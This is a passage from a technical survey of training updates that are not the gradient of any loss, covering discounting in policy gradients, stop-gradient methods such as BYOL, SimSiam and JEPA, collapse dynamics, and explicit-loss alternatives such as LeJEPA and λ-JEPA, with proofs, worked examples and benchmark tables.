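| LSD | slim | 26.9 | 47.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

The slim versions use about half the memory of training without a stop-gradient, and about two thirds that of the earlier placements. Slim ESD gave the best images of the three ESD versions at every number of steps. Slim LSD matched the earlier placement at 10 and 100 steps but did much worse in a single step. In short runs on ImageNet, slim ESD had a one-step FID of 128.7, against 195.1 for the earlier placement, and slim LSD had 159.5, against 152.8 for the earlier placement.

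Knowing the fixed points isn't enough to tell which method trains best. The earlier LSD placement made the best single-step images on CIFAR-10, although nobody had characterised its stationary points.

### From functions to networks

The theorem and the convergence proofs assume that training can change f freely at each input, that steps are infinitely small, and that averages over the data are exact. A real network has a limited number of parameters, and changing one alters the output for many inputs at once. Its update is zero when the remaining error is, on average, at right angles to every change in output that the parameters can make. This can happen while the error is not zero, as it does at the projected fixed points of linear TD learning.

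Sharing parameters can also make a stable fixed point unstable. In the two-state problem with equal data, if each value could move freely towards its target, the value of state 2 would decay to 0 and the value of state 1 would follow. With the single weight w, both values grow without limit, although the target operator and its fixed point are the same. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that finite networks trained on random batches may behave differently from their theory. Their image experiments show that the slim placements can work in such networks, but the proofs don't explain why sharing weights doesn't cause the same instability there.

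## Whether any loss fits these updates

Temporal-difference learning and MeanFlow can converge even though their updates are not the gradient of any function. For policy gradients and BYOL, there might be an objective that nobody has thought of yet. If there is none, the hidden-objective view can't be exactly right, but the game and fixed-point views don't depend on there being one. Two papers use the symmetry test to prove that, in general, no such objective exists.

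### A missing discount in policy gradients

In a task with many steps, a reinforcement-learning program usually aims to maximise the discounted return, the sum of the discounted rewards from the start. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted return from state s onwards if the agent takes action a there. The gradient of the discounted return is then

E[Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π is the policy, the agent's probability of choosing each action.

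In the exact gradient, the discount appears both inside Q and as the outer factor γᵗ. Common implementations drop only the outer factor. With γ = 0.99, this factor falls to 0.7% by step 500, so the exact gradient would barely train the agent's behaviour late in an episode.

For several years, nobody knew whether the shortened formula was the gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas proved in 2020 that in general it isn't, and published a revision with corrections to the mathematics in October 2026. Their counterexample has two decisions. In state 1, action 1 leads to state 2 and action 2 ends the episode. In state 2, action 1 earns a reward of 1, action 2 earns nothing, and the episode ends either way. The agent chooses action 1 with probability p₁ in state 1 and p₂ in state 2, and these probabilities have separate logits, θ₁ and θ₂.

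In state 1, action 1 is worth γp₂ and action 2 is worth nothing, so the average update to θ₁ is γp₂ times p₁(1 − p₁), the slope of p₁ in its logit. The agent reaches state 2 with probability p₁, and there the average update to θ₂ is p₂(1 − p₂). The update field is therefore

F₁ = γ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂ and F₂ = p₁ p₂(1 − p₂).

Differentiating F₁ by θ₂ gives γ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂). Differentiating F₂ by θ₁ gives the same product without γ. The two cross-derivatives differ by

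(1 − γ) p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂),

which is positive at every parameter setting when γ is below 1. No function has this field as its gradient, even within a small region. Restoring the outer factor multiplies F₂ by γ, and the field becomes the gradient of γp₁p₂, the discounted return.

Nota and Thomas also show where the asymmetry comes from. They rewrite the shortened formula as

Σ d(s) ∇V(s),

summed over the states, where V(s) is the discounted value of state s. The weight d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus 1 − γ times the expected number of later visits. These weights are right because each step i then receives a total credit of

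γⁱ + (1 − γ)(γⁱ⁻¹ + … + γ + 1) = 1,

which is what dropping the outer factor amounts to. Each ∇V(s) is a true gradient, but d(s) also depends on the policy, and the update treats it as a constant. In the two-copy description, V contains the first copy of the parameters and d the second, so the update is a semi-gradient even though the program may contain no explicit stop-gradient for d.

The problem disappears when γ = 1 or when every episode has a single step. It therefore doesn't affect language-model surrogates such as GRPO, which give every token of an answer the same undiscounted advantage.

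### Convergence to the worst policy

An update without a potential might still end at a good policy, as in the example above, where both probabilities rise from any starting point. In another example, by Nota and Thomas, it ends at the worst policy. A single parameter sets the probability p of action 1 in every state, and γ = 0, so Q counts only the immediate reward. In the starting state, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives −1. In the next state, action 1 gives −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 gives 2 and leads to a reward of −100. Always choosing action 1 gives the highest discounted return, 1, and the highest undiscounted return, 99.

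The starting state raises the parameter at the rate 2p(1 − p), and the second state lowers it at twice that rate. The total is −2p(1 − p), so p falls towards 0. The discounted return approaches −1 and the undiscounted return −99, the lowest values any policy can have. With the outer factor, the second state would have no weight and p would rise towards 1.

A discount of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist in longer tasks with discounts of 0.99 and above. States also share parameters whenever a neural network represents the policy.

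Since this example has only one parameter, its update does have a potential. The discounted return is 2p − 1, whose gradient is 2p(1 − p), so the program performs exact gradient descent on the return, which it should increase. Together, the two examples show that whether an update has a potential does not determine whether it reaches a good policy.

Nota and Thomas then reviewed the papers behind all eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight omit the outer factor, and only one of the papers points this out. The papers that introduced A3C and ACKTR contain incorrect gradient formulas. The A3C paper, for instance, gives ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)·Rₜ as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of E[Rₜ], where Rₜ is the discounted return from step t, but E[Rₜ] also depends on the other actions in the episode. A third paper overstated an earlier result, and three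 others contain statements that Nota and Thomas call misleading.

The theorem doesn't fully cover all eight algorithms. Some learn from old data or rescale the gradient, and others, such as PPO, take several steps on a surrogate objective built from one batch. While that batch stays fixed, the surrogate is an ordinary function with a gradient, but the proof concerns the vector field that arises when the policy also determines the data.

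It is still unclear why the shortened formula works so well in practice. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) offers two explanations, depending on the goal. If the goal is the undiscounted return, the outer factor should be missing, and the discount inside Q is a compromise between bias, variance and how well a network can represent the values. If the goal is the discounted return, the extra weight on later steps acts as an auxiliary task that helps the network learn. Both explanations start from the designer's intended objective, and a proof about the update field can't rule out such an objective.

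### The proof for BYOL and SimSiam

The proof by Ponce and colleagues that BYOL and SimSiam have no potential either, as Grill and colleagues had conjectured for BYOL, runs as follows. Let the encoder f have parameters θ and the predictor g have parameters ψ. From one view x of an image, the network makes the prediction u = g(f(x)). The target is v = f(y), where y is the other view, and a stop-gradient covers v. For half the squared error, the library returns

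P = (∂u/∂θ)ᵀ(u − v) for the encoder and Q = (∂u/∂ψ)ᵀ(u − v) for the predictor.

A potential would require the derivative of P by ψ to match the derivative of Q by θ. Both contain the second derivatives of u multiplied by the error u − v, and both contain the product of ∂u/∂θ and ∂u/∂ψ. These parts agree. But v changes with θ, so the derivative of Q has an extra term with no counterpart in the derivative of P, because v doesn't depend on ψ. The difference is the average over the data of

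(∂v/∂θ)ᵀ(∂u/∂ψ).

This product compares how the encoder moves the target with how the predictor moves the prediction. If both networks end in a linear layer, as they usually do, we can choose the final layers so that the target and prediction move in the same direction, which makes the product nonzero. The product could still average to zero over a particular dataset, but mixing in a small proportion of pairs close to one where it is nonzero would make the average nonzero. The updates therefore have no potential except on specially balanced data. Adding a penalty on large weights doesn't change this, because it adds nothing to these cross-derivatives.

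The smallest case has one number for each part. Let the encoder multiply its input by a and the predictor multiply the result by b, so that u = abx and v = ay. Write ρ for the average of x² and τ for the average of xy. The returned gradients are

ab(ρb − τ) for a and a²(ρb − τ) for b.

The updates' cross-derivatives are a(2ρb − τ) and 2a(ρb − τ), which differ by aτ. They agree only if the encoder outputs zero or the two views are uncorrelated.

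This argument covers SimSiam, where the target shares the encoder's weights. A shorter one is enough for BYOL with separate target weights ξ, the case Grill and colleagues had in mind. The predictor's update depends on ξ, because ξ produces the target, but the moving average that updates ξ uses only the online encoder's weights and not the predictor's. The derivative of the predictor's update with respect to ξ is therefore nonzero in general, while the derivative of ξ's update with respect to the predictor's weights is zero.

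Ponce and colleagues also show that the points where training stops are generally not stationary points of the printed loss. In a linear network, these fixed points depend only on how x varies and how x and y vary together, so adding independent noise to y doesn't move them. The noise does change the gradient of the printed loss, because it makes the target less predictable and a smaller encoder would reduce its effect. A nonzero encoder therefore can't be stationary for the printed loss both with and without the noise.

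### An experiment with video

To see what happens in a large network, Ponce and colleagues trained a model to recognise actions in videos, using the code of V-JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts the features of hidden parts of its input from the visible parts, with a predictor and a slowly moving target much like BYOL's. They trained their model for 300,000 steps with the moving average and for another 300,000 with only a stop-gradient.

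In both runs, the printed loss reached its lowest value early and then rose, and the size of the parameter changes never approached zero. Accuracy on two sets of action labels still improved at first, then fell in the stop-gradient run and levelled off in the moving-average run.

The printed loss rose, which is good evidence that training doesn't minimise it. The parameters' continued movement is weaker evidence. The experiment used a constant learning rate and a random batch at each step, so ordinary gradient descent on a real loss would also have kept the parameters moving. The experiment also measured absolute error, whereas the proof is about squared error.

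### Why plain descent collapses

Because no potential is available, Ponce and colleagues studied the updates directly as a path through parameter space, following earlier work on linear networks. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) proved, under an assumption about the data and weights, that a linear SimSiam without the stop-gradient shrinks to zero. Ponce and colleagues gave a short proof that doesn't need the assumption.

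Let the encoder be a matrix A and the predictor a matrix B. The full loss is

½E‖BAx − Ay‖² + ½λ(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²),

where λ is the weight decay, the strength of the penalty on large weights. Doubling A doubles the error BAx − Ay and quadruples every term that contains A. For any function with this property, the inner product of A with the gradient is twice the function's value. Under plain descent, ½‖A‖² therefore changes at the rate

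−E‖BAx − Ay‖² − λ‖A‖².

Neither term can be positive, so the encoder shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt) for any predictor. With the stop-gradient, the first term becomes −E[BAx · (BAx − Ay)]. This is positive when the prediction points in the same direction as the target but is much shorter, so the encoder can then grow.

Tian and colleagues also found that weight decay balances the encoder and predictor when both have the same learning rate. It drives the difference between BᵀB and AAᵀ to zero, so the predictor can't learn without the encoder learning too. This may explain why BYOL with a linear predictor reached about 71% accuracy without weight decay and 74.5% with it on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

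The argument that BYOL reduces conditional variance requires a predictor that is always close to optimal. In another experiment, Tian and colleagues replaced the linear predictor with the best one they could compute from running averages, and accuracy was at most 41%, compared with 74–75% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent. Errors in the running averages may explain some of the gap, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better predictors simply make training follow the hidden objective more closely.

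### A worked example with two circles

The case with one number for each part shows how a useful solution and collapse can both attract. With weight decay, the stop-gradient updates are

da/dt = a(b(τ − ρb) − λ) and db/dt = a²(τ − ρb) − λb.

The difference a² − b² shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), which is the balancing law again. Once a = b, both equations reduce to

da/dt = −a(ρa² − τa + λ).

Ponce and colleagues ran simulations with ρ = 3, τ = 2 and λ = 0.1. The bracket is then zero at

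a = (2 ± √(4 − 1.2))/6,

which gives about 0.054 and 0.612. Between these values a grows, and outside them it shrinks. Training that starts on this line above 0.054 therefore ends at 0.612, and training that starts below 0.054 collapses to zero.

On the line a = b, only one effective parameter is left, so a potential exists there. It is ¾a⁴ − ⅔a³ + 0.05a², which equals −0.029 at the useful solution and 0 at collapse. This resembles the hidden loss that Halvagal and colleagues' equations imply for a linear network. The printed loss, however, is higher at the useful solution than at collapse. If y varies as much as x, the prediction error contributes 0.31 to it at the useful solution and nothing at collapse. Away from the line, the cross-derivatives differ by 2a, so no potential exists.

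If the encoder has two outputs, a becomes a point in the plane, and 0.054 and 0.612 are the radii of two circles of fixed points. Training moves away from the inner circle and towards the outer one. The outer circle attracts as a whole, but no single point on it does, because rotating all the outputs turns one fixed point into another.

Ponce and colleagues repeated the simulation 10,000 times with random starting points and random values of ρ, τ and λ. Every run converged. With the moving average, 92.8% ended on the outer circle, compared with 82.0% for the stop-gradient alone, and the rest collapsed. But nonzero fixed points exist only if τ² is at least 4ρλ, which holds in only about half of all draws from the ranges the paper gives. The percentages must therefore come from a selection of the draws or from different ranges.

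Encoders with several inputs can have unstable fixed points like the inner circle, so Ponce and colleagues go too far in stating that these don't occur and that the useful fixed points are in general stable. If two inputs are uncorrelated, training can split into two independent copies of the one-input problem. With one copy at its inner radius and the other at its outer radius, the encoder is at a fixed point, but training moves away from it after a small push to the first copy. A slight correlation between the inputs wouldn't remove this instability. The one-input case does show that some useful solutions attract nearby paths, which is enough to explain how training can avoid collapse without minimising a loss.

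### When collapse is unstable

Training that starts close to collapse can still escape it if small outputs grow. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, worked out when this happens in linear JEPAs. They held the predictor fixed and compared two forces on each direction of the encoder. The drive pulls the output towards the target, and the decay is the shrinkage caused by the prediction's own size. A direction grows from near zero if the drive exceeds the decay.

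In the example above, the drive on a is 2b and the decay is 3b², plus 0.1 for weight decay:

| Predictor b | Drive | Decay | Encoder near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | shrinks |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | grows |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.10 | shrinks |

The encoder grows when b is between 0.054 and 0.612, the same limits as before. Without weight decay there is no lower limit, and the ratio of drive to decay is inversely proportional to b. A large initial predictor can therefore stop the encoder from growing.

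The speed of the moving average doesn't affect whether a direction escapes. If σ is the decay, μ the ratio of drive to decay, and β the speed at which the target follows the encoder, the growth rate r solves

r² + (β + σ)r + βσ(1 − μ) = 0.

For any β, this has a positive solution exactly when μ is greater than 1. A slower target only slows the escape or the collapse.

Real programs train the predictor too. De Melo Costa and colleagues prove that this barely matters at first, because the predictor's gradient is proportional to the square of the encoder's size, which is tiny near collapse. But weight decay on the predictor can bring the encoder back to collapse. In the example, suppose the predictor b starts at 0.3 and the encoder a at 0.001. At first a grows, but b shrinks at 10% per unit of time. By the time b falls below 0.054, a has grown only about sevenfold, and it then shrinks back to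 zero. Collapse can therefore be unstable when the predictor is fixed and still be attracting when both parts change.

De Melo Costa and colleagues tested the theory on more than 800 configurations of small JEPAs trained on tabular data. They used the initial weights to count the directions that should escape, then compared the count with the effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the trained features use. The correlation was 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on a third. Larger initial predictors led to lower accuracy, as the theory predicted.

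The theory also suggested starting the predictor close to the identity. For an image model trained on 100 ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy from 37.1% to 42.7%. Freezing the new predictor at its starting point, however, made the features collapse and erased the whole gain, so the predictor also has to learn. The printed loss was again misleading. In one group of runs on tabular data, the standard predictor reached a loss of 0.000 with 28% accuracy, while the new predictor ended at a loss of 0.457 with 43% accuracy.

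Large networks can also recover from a poor initialisation. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which BYOL with a linear predictor did so within 10 to 20 passes through the data.

### Quantities that fall anyway

An update without a potential may still steadily lower some quantity. Engineers who study stability call this quantity a Lyapunov function, and they have known for decades that one usually exists. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) surveys the results. If every path that starts near a fixed point stays near it and converges to it, and the update varies smoothly enough, then some smooth function decreases along all of those paths. Zubov's construction can extend the function to the whole region from which paths lead to the fixed point. Later theorems replace the point with a set, such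 as the outer circle in the example.

The standard construction, due to the mathematician Massera, adds up some function of the distance from the fixed point along the entire future path from a given starting point. This total falls as training proceeds because less of the path remains.

With damping, the reversed product has the update (b − ca, −a − cb), and the distance from the origin shrinks as e^(−ct). Integrating the squared distance over the rest of training gives (a² + b²)/(2c). Training lowers this quantity at every moment, even though the update is not the gradient of any function, since its cross-derivatives are 1 and −1 rather than equal. Without damping, the path is a closed circle, so no function can decrease all the way along it.

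Massera's method for constructing a Lyapunov function requires the entire future path, so it can't predict where training will end. It works equally well when training ends badly. In the BYOL example, collapse attracts nearby paths, so it has a Lyapunov function too.

### Changing how distance is measured

A Lyapunov function can even become a loss that training descends by a kind of gradient. Ordinary gradient descent takes the steepest way down when a step of a given length counts the same in every direction. If we measure length differently, the steepest direction changes. A metric M, a symmetric matrix that assigns a positive length to every direction, turns descent on a loss L into

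dθ/dt = −M⁻¹∇L,

known as natural gradient descent. The metric may differ from point to point.

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show that any continuous update that lowers L has this form, extending earlier work by McLachlan and colleagues and by Bárta and colleagues. Let g be the update and y = −∇L. Since L falls, the inner product y·g is positive, and we can define

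M = yyᵀ/(y·g) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

where the vectors uᵢ span all directions at right angles to g. Multiplying M by g gives y, because the first term returns y and the others vanish. Hence g = M⁻¹y = −M⁻¹∇L. With discrete steps, the result still holds if the learning rate is small enough.

In Nota and Thomas's two-decision example, the update is the gradient of the undiscounted return, p₁p₂, with the θ₁ component multiplied by γ. This is gradient ascent on the undiscounted return with a slightly lower learning rate for θ₁, which is a very mild change of metric. The proof that no objective has this update as its gradient is correct, but the update still raises the undiscounted return at every step.

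Other fields need much more distortion. Shoji and colleagues show that the best metric stretches some directions more than others by a factor that depends on the angle ψ between the update and the negative gradient. The ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue is

(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|).

At 60° the ratio is about 14. For the damped reversed product with c = 0.1 and L = ½(a² + b²), the angle is about 84° and the ratio is 402. As the damping goes to zero, the update becomes perpendicular to the gradient and the ratio grows without limit. The ratio is thus a rough measure of how artificial the description is. The metric also rotates as the parameters change position, so it has no single value at the origin.

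Shoji and colleagues also applied their formula to feedback alignment on handwritten digits. The training loss averaged over a window of steps fell, although the loss didn't fall at every step. A falling average is enough for a version of the theorem. They conjecture that every sequence of updates that improves some measure of performance is natural gradient descent on a suitable loss.

This justifies the word "descent" but doesn't identify a single loss, because many losses fit the same update. In the two-state temporal-difference example, the errors in the two values, e_A and e_B, change at the rates 0.9e_B − e_A and −e_B. The quantity e_A² + k·e_B² falls along every path for any k above about 0.2, so k = 1 and k = 100 both give valid losses. An estimate that is wrong by 1 only at A has a loss of 1 in both cases. An estimate that is wrong by 0.5 only at B has a loss of 0.25 with k = 1 and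 25 with k = 100, so which estimate is better depends on k. Both losses are lowest at the fixed point, where both errors are zero.

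## Whether an explicit loss would do better

A programmer can write down a loss whose minimum is the wanted result and follow its full gradient, rather than search for a loss that fits an edited update. If this works, the printed loss measures progress, and standard theory guarantees that small enough steps keep lowering it until the gradient vanishes. The program also needs less tuning, because it has no moving average to schedule and no predictor that must be kept up to date with an encoder. This approach has worked well in self-supervised learning, the field of BYOL and SimSiam, but in value learning the most obvious explicit loss has its minimum in the wrong place.

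### Penalising collapse directly

A network that gives the same output for every input predicts the other view's output perfectly, so an explicit loss needs a term that penalises constant outputs. VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, adds two terms. One penalises any output whose standard deviation over the batch falls below a threshold. The other penalises covariances between outputs, so that they don't all carry the same information. The gradient flows through both views, with no stop-gradient and no predictor.

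In the earlier encoder z = w₁a + w₂b, a is the same in both views and each view draws b afresh. The two outputs differ by w₂(b − b′), so their average squared distance is 2w₂². If a penalty holds the variance w₁² + w₂² at 1, this distance is smallest at w₂ = 0 and w₁ = ±1. Training with the full gradient now keeps the stable feature a and drops the unstable feature b, a result that previously required a stop-gradient.

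But variances and covariances don't determine the whole distribution. Let the encoder's first output x follow a standard normal distribution, and let its second output be x or −x with equal probability. Both outputs have variance 1 and their covariance is 0, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are zero, yet every point lies on one of two crossing lines.

### Why LeJEPA aims at a Gaussian

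In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that outputs whose later use is unknown should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same variance in every direction.

The first part of the argument concerns linear classifiers and regressions trained on the frozen outputs. The random error in a fitted coefficient is inversely proportional to the variance of the output it multiplies. Two uncorrelated outputs with a variance of 1 each give a total error of 1 + 1 = 2 units, while variances of 1.8 and 0.2, which have the same sum, give 0.56 + 5 = 5.56. Equal variances are therefore the safest choice. If the regression also penalises large coefficients, unequal variances always increase the bias for at least one task.

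This shows that the variances should be equal, but not that the distribution should be Gaussian. To show that, Balestriero and LeCun consider methods that predict a label by averaging over nearby examples. The bias of these methods depends on how steeply the log density changes. For a given total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises this steepness.

Both results are guarantees about the worst case over all possible tasks. Most users care about particular tasks, such as recognising objects, and a less even distribution could serve them better. The theorem gives a reasonable default, but it can't show that LeJEPA will beat a method whose implicit biases happen to suit the task.

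### Testing random projections

Comparing a distribution in hundreds of dimensions with a Gaussian directly would be slow and need a great deal of data. LeJEPA's penalty, SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization), instead uses the fact that a distribution is a standard isotropic Gaussian exactly when its projection onto every line through the origin is a standard bell curve. At each training step, the program draws random directions, projects the batch onto each one, and tests each list of projected numbers against the bell curve.

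The test, which Epps and Pulley published in 1983, compares the batch's averages of cos(tx) and sin(tx) with those of a standard bell curve. For the bell curve, the average of cos(tx) is e^(−t²/2) and the average of sin(tx) is 0, for every t. The program computes the batch averages at 17 values of t between −5 and 5, then adds up the weighted squared differences.

If every output collapses to 0, the cosine average is 1 for every t, but at t = 2 it should be 0.135. The two crossing lines fail too. Half of their points land exactly on 0 when projected onto the diagonal, and the rest have variance 2, so the cosine average at t = 2 is 0.51.

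Balestriero and LeCun chose this test partly because its gradient stays bounded however far an output strays. Tests based on higher powers of the outputs can produce enormous gradients, and tests that sort the outputs are hard to differentiate and to run across many processors. The computation this test needs grows only in proportion to the batch size. Drawing new directions at every step also helps a great deal, and 16 new directions could outperform thousands of fixed ones.

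The complete loss is

(1 − λ) · prediction + λ · SIGReg.

The prediction term measures how far the outputs for several views of each image, usually two large crops and six small ones, lie from the average output of the large crops. The loss has only one trade-off parameter, λ, which Balestriero and LeCun recommend setting to 0.05. Its gradient is still slightly biased, because the test is computed on a batch instead of the whole dataset. The bias is inversely proportional to the batch size, and they found it harmless with batches as small as 16.

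### What LeJEPA achieved

A ViT-H/14, a vision transformer with about 600 million parameters, reached 79% in linear evaluation on ImageNet when trained with LeJEPA. Around 50 small networks from eight architectural families, trained with the same unchanged method on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, all reached between 91.5% and 95%.

Other settings still matter when the loss has only one weight. Changing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 moved ImageNet accuracy only between 72.2% and 74.7%, but using one large crop instead of two, with ten views in total, cut it from 74.1% to 69.0%. Balestriero and LeCun also searched over learning rates and weight decay.

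They then tested whether the old safeguards against collapse still improved accuracy. On 100 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 with neither a predictor nor a moving average reached 83.9% accuracy, and using a moving average of the weights in the network that supplies the targets gave 83.5%. The same averaging raised a small vision transformer's accuracy from 81.1% to 84.1%. The moving average was no longer needed to prevent collapse, but it still improved the transformer.

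The best argument for LeJEPA is that its loss tracks accuracy. Across runs with different learning rates, training lengths and values of λ, the rank correlation between the final loss and accuracy was about 85%. Dividing the loss by λ^0.4 raised it to nearly 99%. Choosing the exponent required labels, although the same value worked on several datasets. A user without labels could therefore choose among LeJEPA runs by their loss. Doing so would be a mistake with JEPAs that rely on stop-gradient. In the tabular experiments by De Melo Costa and colleagues, the predictor with the lower loss was less accurate.

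Training was also stable with 1.8 billion parameters, and the loss fell smoothly, whereas the printed loss rose in the video experiment by Ponce and colleagues. The theory predicts a smooth descent on an explicit loss, but it guarantees only a point with zero gradient, which need not be a good one.

LeJEPA's loss penalises collapse, but LeJEPA has still collapsed in practice. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) reports that it often collapsed when time series were altered in the usual ways, while DINO, a method with a moving-average teacher, was stable. A fair comparison required constructing different views for LeJEPA.

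### Comparisons with moving-average teachers

Balestriero and LeCun compared LeJEPA with I-JEPA, a JEPA for still images with a moving-average target network. When they trained classifiers on eight other datasets, a LeJEPA network with 304 million parameters averaged 79.5%, and an I-JEPA network twice its size, trained for three times as many passes, averaged 78.5%. With only one labelled example per class, I-JEPA averaged 30.2% and LeJEPA 29.6%. An improved version of I-JEPA scored highest in both comparisons.

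Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *λ-JEPA*, provide a more even comparison. All the networks in this table trained for 100 passes through ImageNet, and the scores are linear-evaluation accuracies. ViT-S and ViT-B are vision transformers with about 22 and 86 million parameters:

| Method | Protection against collapse | ViT-S | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | explicit penalty | 62.5% | 69.7% |
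| VISReg | explicit penalty | not given | 70.3% |
| λ-JEPA | explicit penalty in two places | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| DINO | moving-average teacher | 70.0% | 73.9% |
| iBOT | moving-average teacher | 70.9% | 77.0% |

LeJEPA is clearly behind both teacher methods here. Demirel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to where the penalty acts. Like most such methods, LeJEPA passes the encoder's features through a small extra network, the projector, and penalises the projector's outputs. After training, users discard the projector and keep the features. Suppose the features are (X, 0), where X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A projector can map them to (X, |X|), whose two components are uncorrelated and have nonzero variance, even though the features vary in only one direction.

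λ-JEPA therefore penalises the features as well as the projector's outputs. For a direction with variance s, its penalty is ½(s − log s − 1), which is 0 at s = 1 and grows without limit as s approaches 0. The design comes from an analysis of two-layer linear networks. Weight decay alone balances the two layers, as Tian and colleagues found for linear self-supervised models. Adding the logarithm keeps the encoder larger than the next layer by a fixed amount in every direction, so no direction can vanish. Demirel and colleagues prove that training approaches this state exponentially fast if the encoder starts with no missing directions. Their proof is for supervised regression, so for image models it is only a motivation.

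With this change, the explicit loss slightly beats DINO on ViT-B and has the best average of all these methods on eight other datasets. The methods that use a teacher lead again with longer training. After 400 passes, λ-JEPA reached 76.0%, against 77.2% for DINO and 78.5% for iBOT, though Demirel and colleagues had not retuned λ-JEPA for the longer run.

Results on video have changed more. In 2025, Ponce and colleagues wrote that VICReg and similar methods had not yet proved successful at recognising actions in videos. A year later, λ-JEPA scored 48.3% on a benchmark of actions that depend on the order of events, compared with 42.5% for V-JEPA 2, which uses a moving-average teacher. Both networks were ViT-B-sized, but their training lengths and evaluation methods were not fully matched.

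The strongest image models of 2025 and 2026, with up to 7 billion parameters, still use a moving-average teacher. For comparison, nobody appears to have trained a model of that size using only an explicit loss, with the same data and computing power.

### Models that use both

*Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues, 2026) describes JEM, a model from Meta that combines a moving-average teacher with explicit penalties. JEM assigns each small patch of an image to one of 4,096 learned categories, and the student network is trained to match the teacher's assignments. The main penalty favours confident assignments for individual patches and even use of the categories across the batch.

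In tests of a model with 300 million parameters, removing this penalty cut ImageNet accuracy from 82.8% to 10.3%. Removing the moving average instead left accuracy at 83.0%, although a score for labelling image regions fell from 48.1 to 47.0. So the explicit penalty prevented collapse, and its weight barely mattered across a wide range of nonzero values.

At 7 billion parameters, JEM reached 86.9% on ImageNet and 54.4 on region labelling. DINOv2, an earlier Meta method that Seitzer and colleagues retrained on the same data, reached 87.7% and 51.9. DINOv3 did better on both, with 89.0% and 55.9, but it trained on 12 times as many images and for about twice as long. These results show that explicit penalties work at a large scale, but all three methods have a teacher, so we can't tell from them what would happen without one.

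Where there is no explicit penalty, the gradient edits remain essential. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, removed them one at a time from I-JEPA and from their own variant, S-JEPA. The variant gives the predictor a random input that stands for whatever the visible part of the image leaves open. They trained on 100 ImageNet classes, so guessing would give 1%. The table also gives the effective rank of the features:

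| Safeguards | I-JEPA accuracy | I-JEPA rank | S-JEPA accuracy | S-JEPA rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving average and stop-gradient | 61.1% | 187 | 63.9% | 201 |
| stop-gradient only | 21.3% | 35 | 41.7% | 76 |
| neither | 1.3% | 8 | 1.2% | 6 |

The random input reduced the harm from removing the moving average but gave no protection without the stop-gradient. But SimSiam works well with a stop-gradient and no moving average, so how much each safeguard contributes depends on the rest of the method.

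Some researchers combine the two approaches. When De Melo Costa and colleagues added SIGReg to I-JEPA, its effective rank rose from 107 to 186. Their own change to the predictor raised it further, and using both worked best. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a method for learning from images and text together, also uses SIGReg with a predictor and a stop-gradient, and calls the two complementary.

In self-supervised learning, methods with an explicit loss and methods with a teacher network can both prevent collapse, so the choice depends on accuracy for a given amount of training. Teacher methods are still slightly more accurate in image classification. For someone with unusual data and few labels, however, a loss that tracks the quality of the learned representation may be more useful than the extra accuracy.

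### An explicit loss with the wrong minimum

Value learning also has an obvious explicit loss, the squared temporal-difference (TD) error, where the TD error is the target minus the state's current value. Removing the stop-gradient from TD learning gives ordinary gradient descent on this loss.

Suppose an episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. With no discount, the true values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. TD learning finds these values because it moves the estimates for B and C toward their own rewards, and the estimate for A toward the average of the other two.

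Now consider the squared TD error. If V_A = ½, an episode through B contributes

(V_B − ½)² + (1 − V_B)²,

which is smallest at V_B = ¾. By symmetry, V_C = ¼. The total error per episode is 0.125 at these wrong values and 0.25 at the true ones, so a programmer who monitored this loss would prefer the wrong answer.

The true values have a higher loss because the move from A is random. Even a perfect estimate for A can't predict whether B or C comes next, and the resulting error adds to the loss. Gradient descent reduces this error by moving the values of B and C closer together. Removing the stop-gradient from MeanFlow similarly moved the destinations of different starting points closer together.

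### Residual gradients and double sampling

Averaging the TD error before squaring it would remove the surprise. At the true values, the TD error at A is +½ or −½, so its average is 0. The squared Bellman error is the sum over states of the squared average TD error. If the program stores a separate value for each state, this sum is zero only at the true values.

The gradient of this loss is hard to estimate. Let δ be the TD error. The gradient of ½(E[δ])² is E[δ]·E[∇δ], a product of two averages. Multiplying δ by ∇δ from the same sample estimates E[δ∇δ] instead, which is the gradient of the squared TD error. An unbiased estimate needs two independent next states from the same starting state, one for each factor, and this requirement is called the double-sampling problem. A simulator can be reset to the starting state to draw a second next state, but this isn't possible with a robot or a log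 of past customers.

At the true values, a single sampled transition to B has δ = ½, and gradient descent lowers V_B. With two independent samples, when the second goes to B, the first goes to C as often as to B. The updates to V_B therefore cancel on average, and the true values don't drift.

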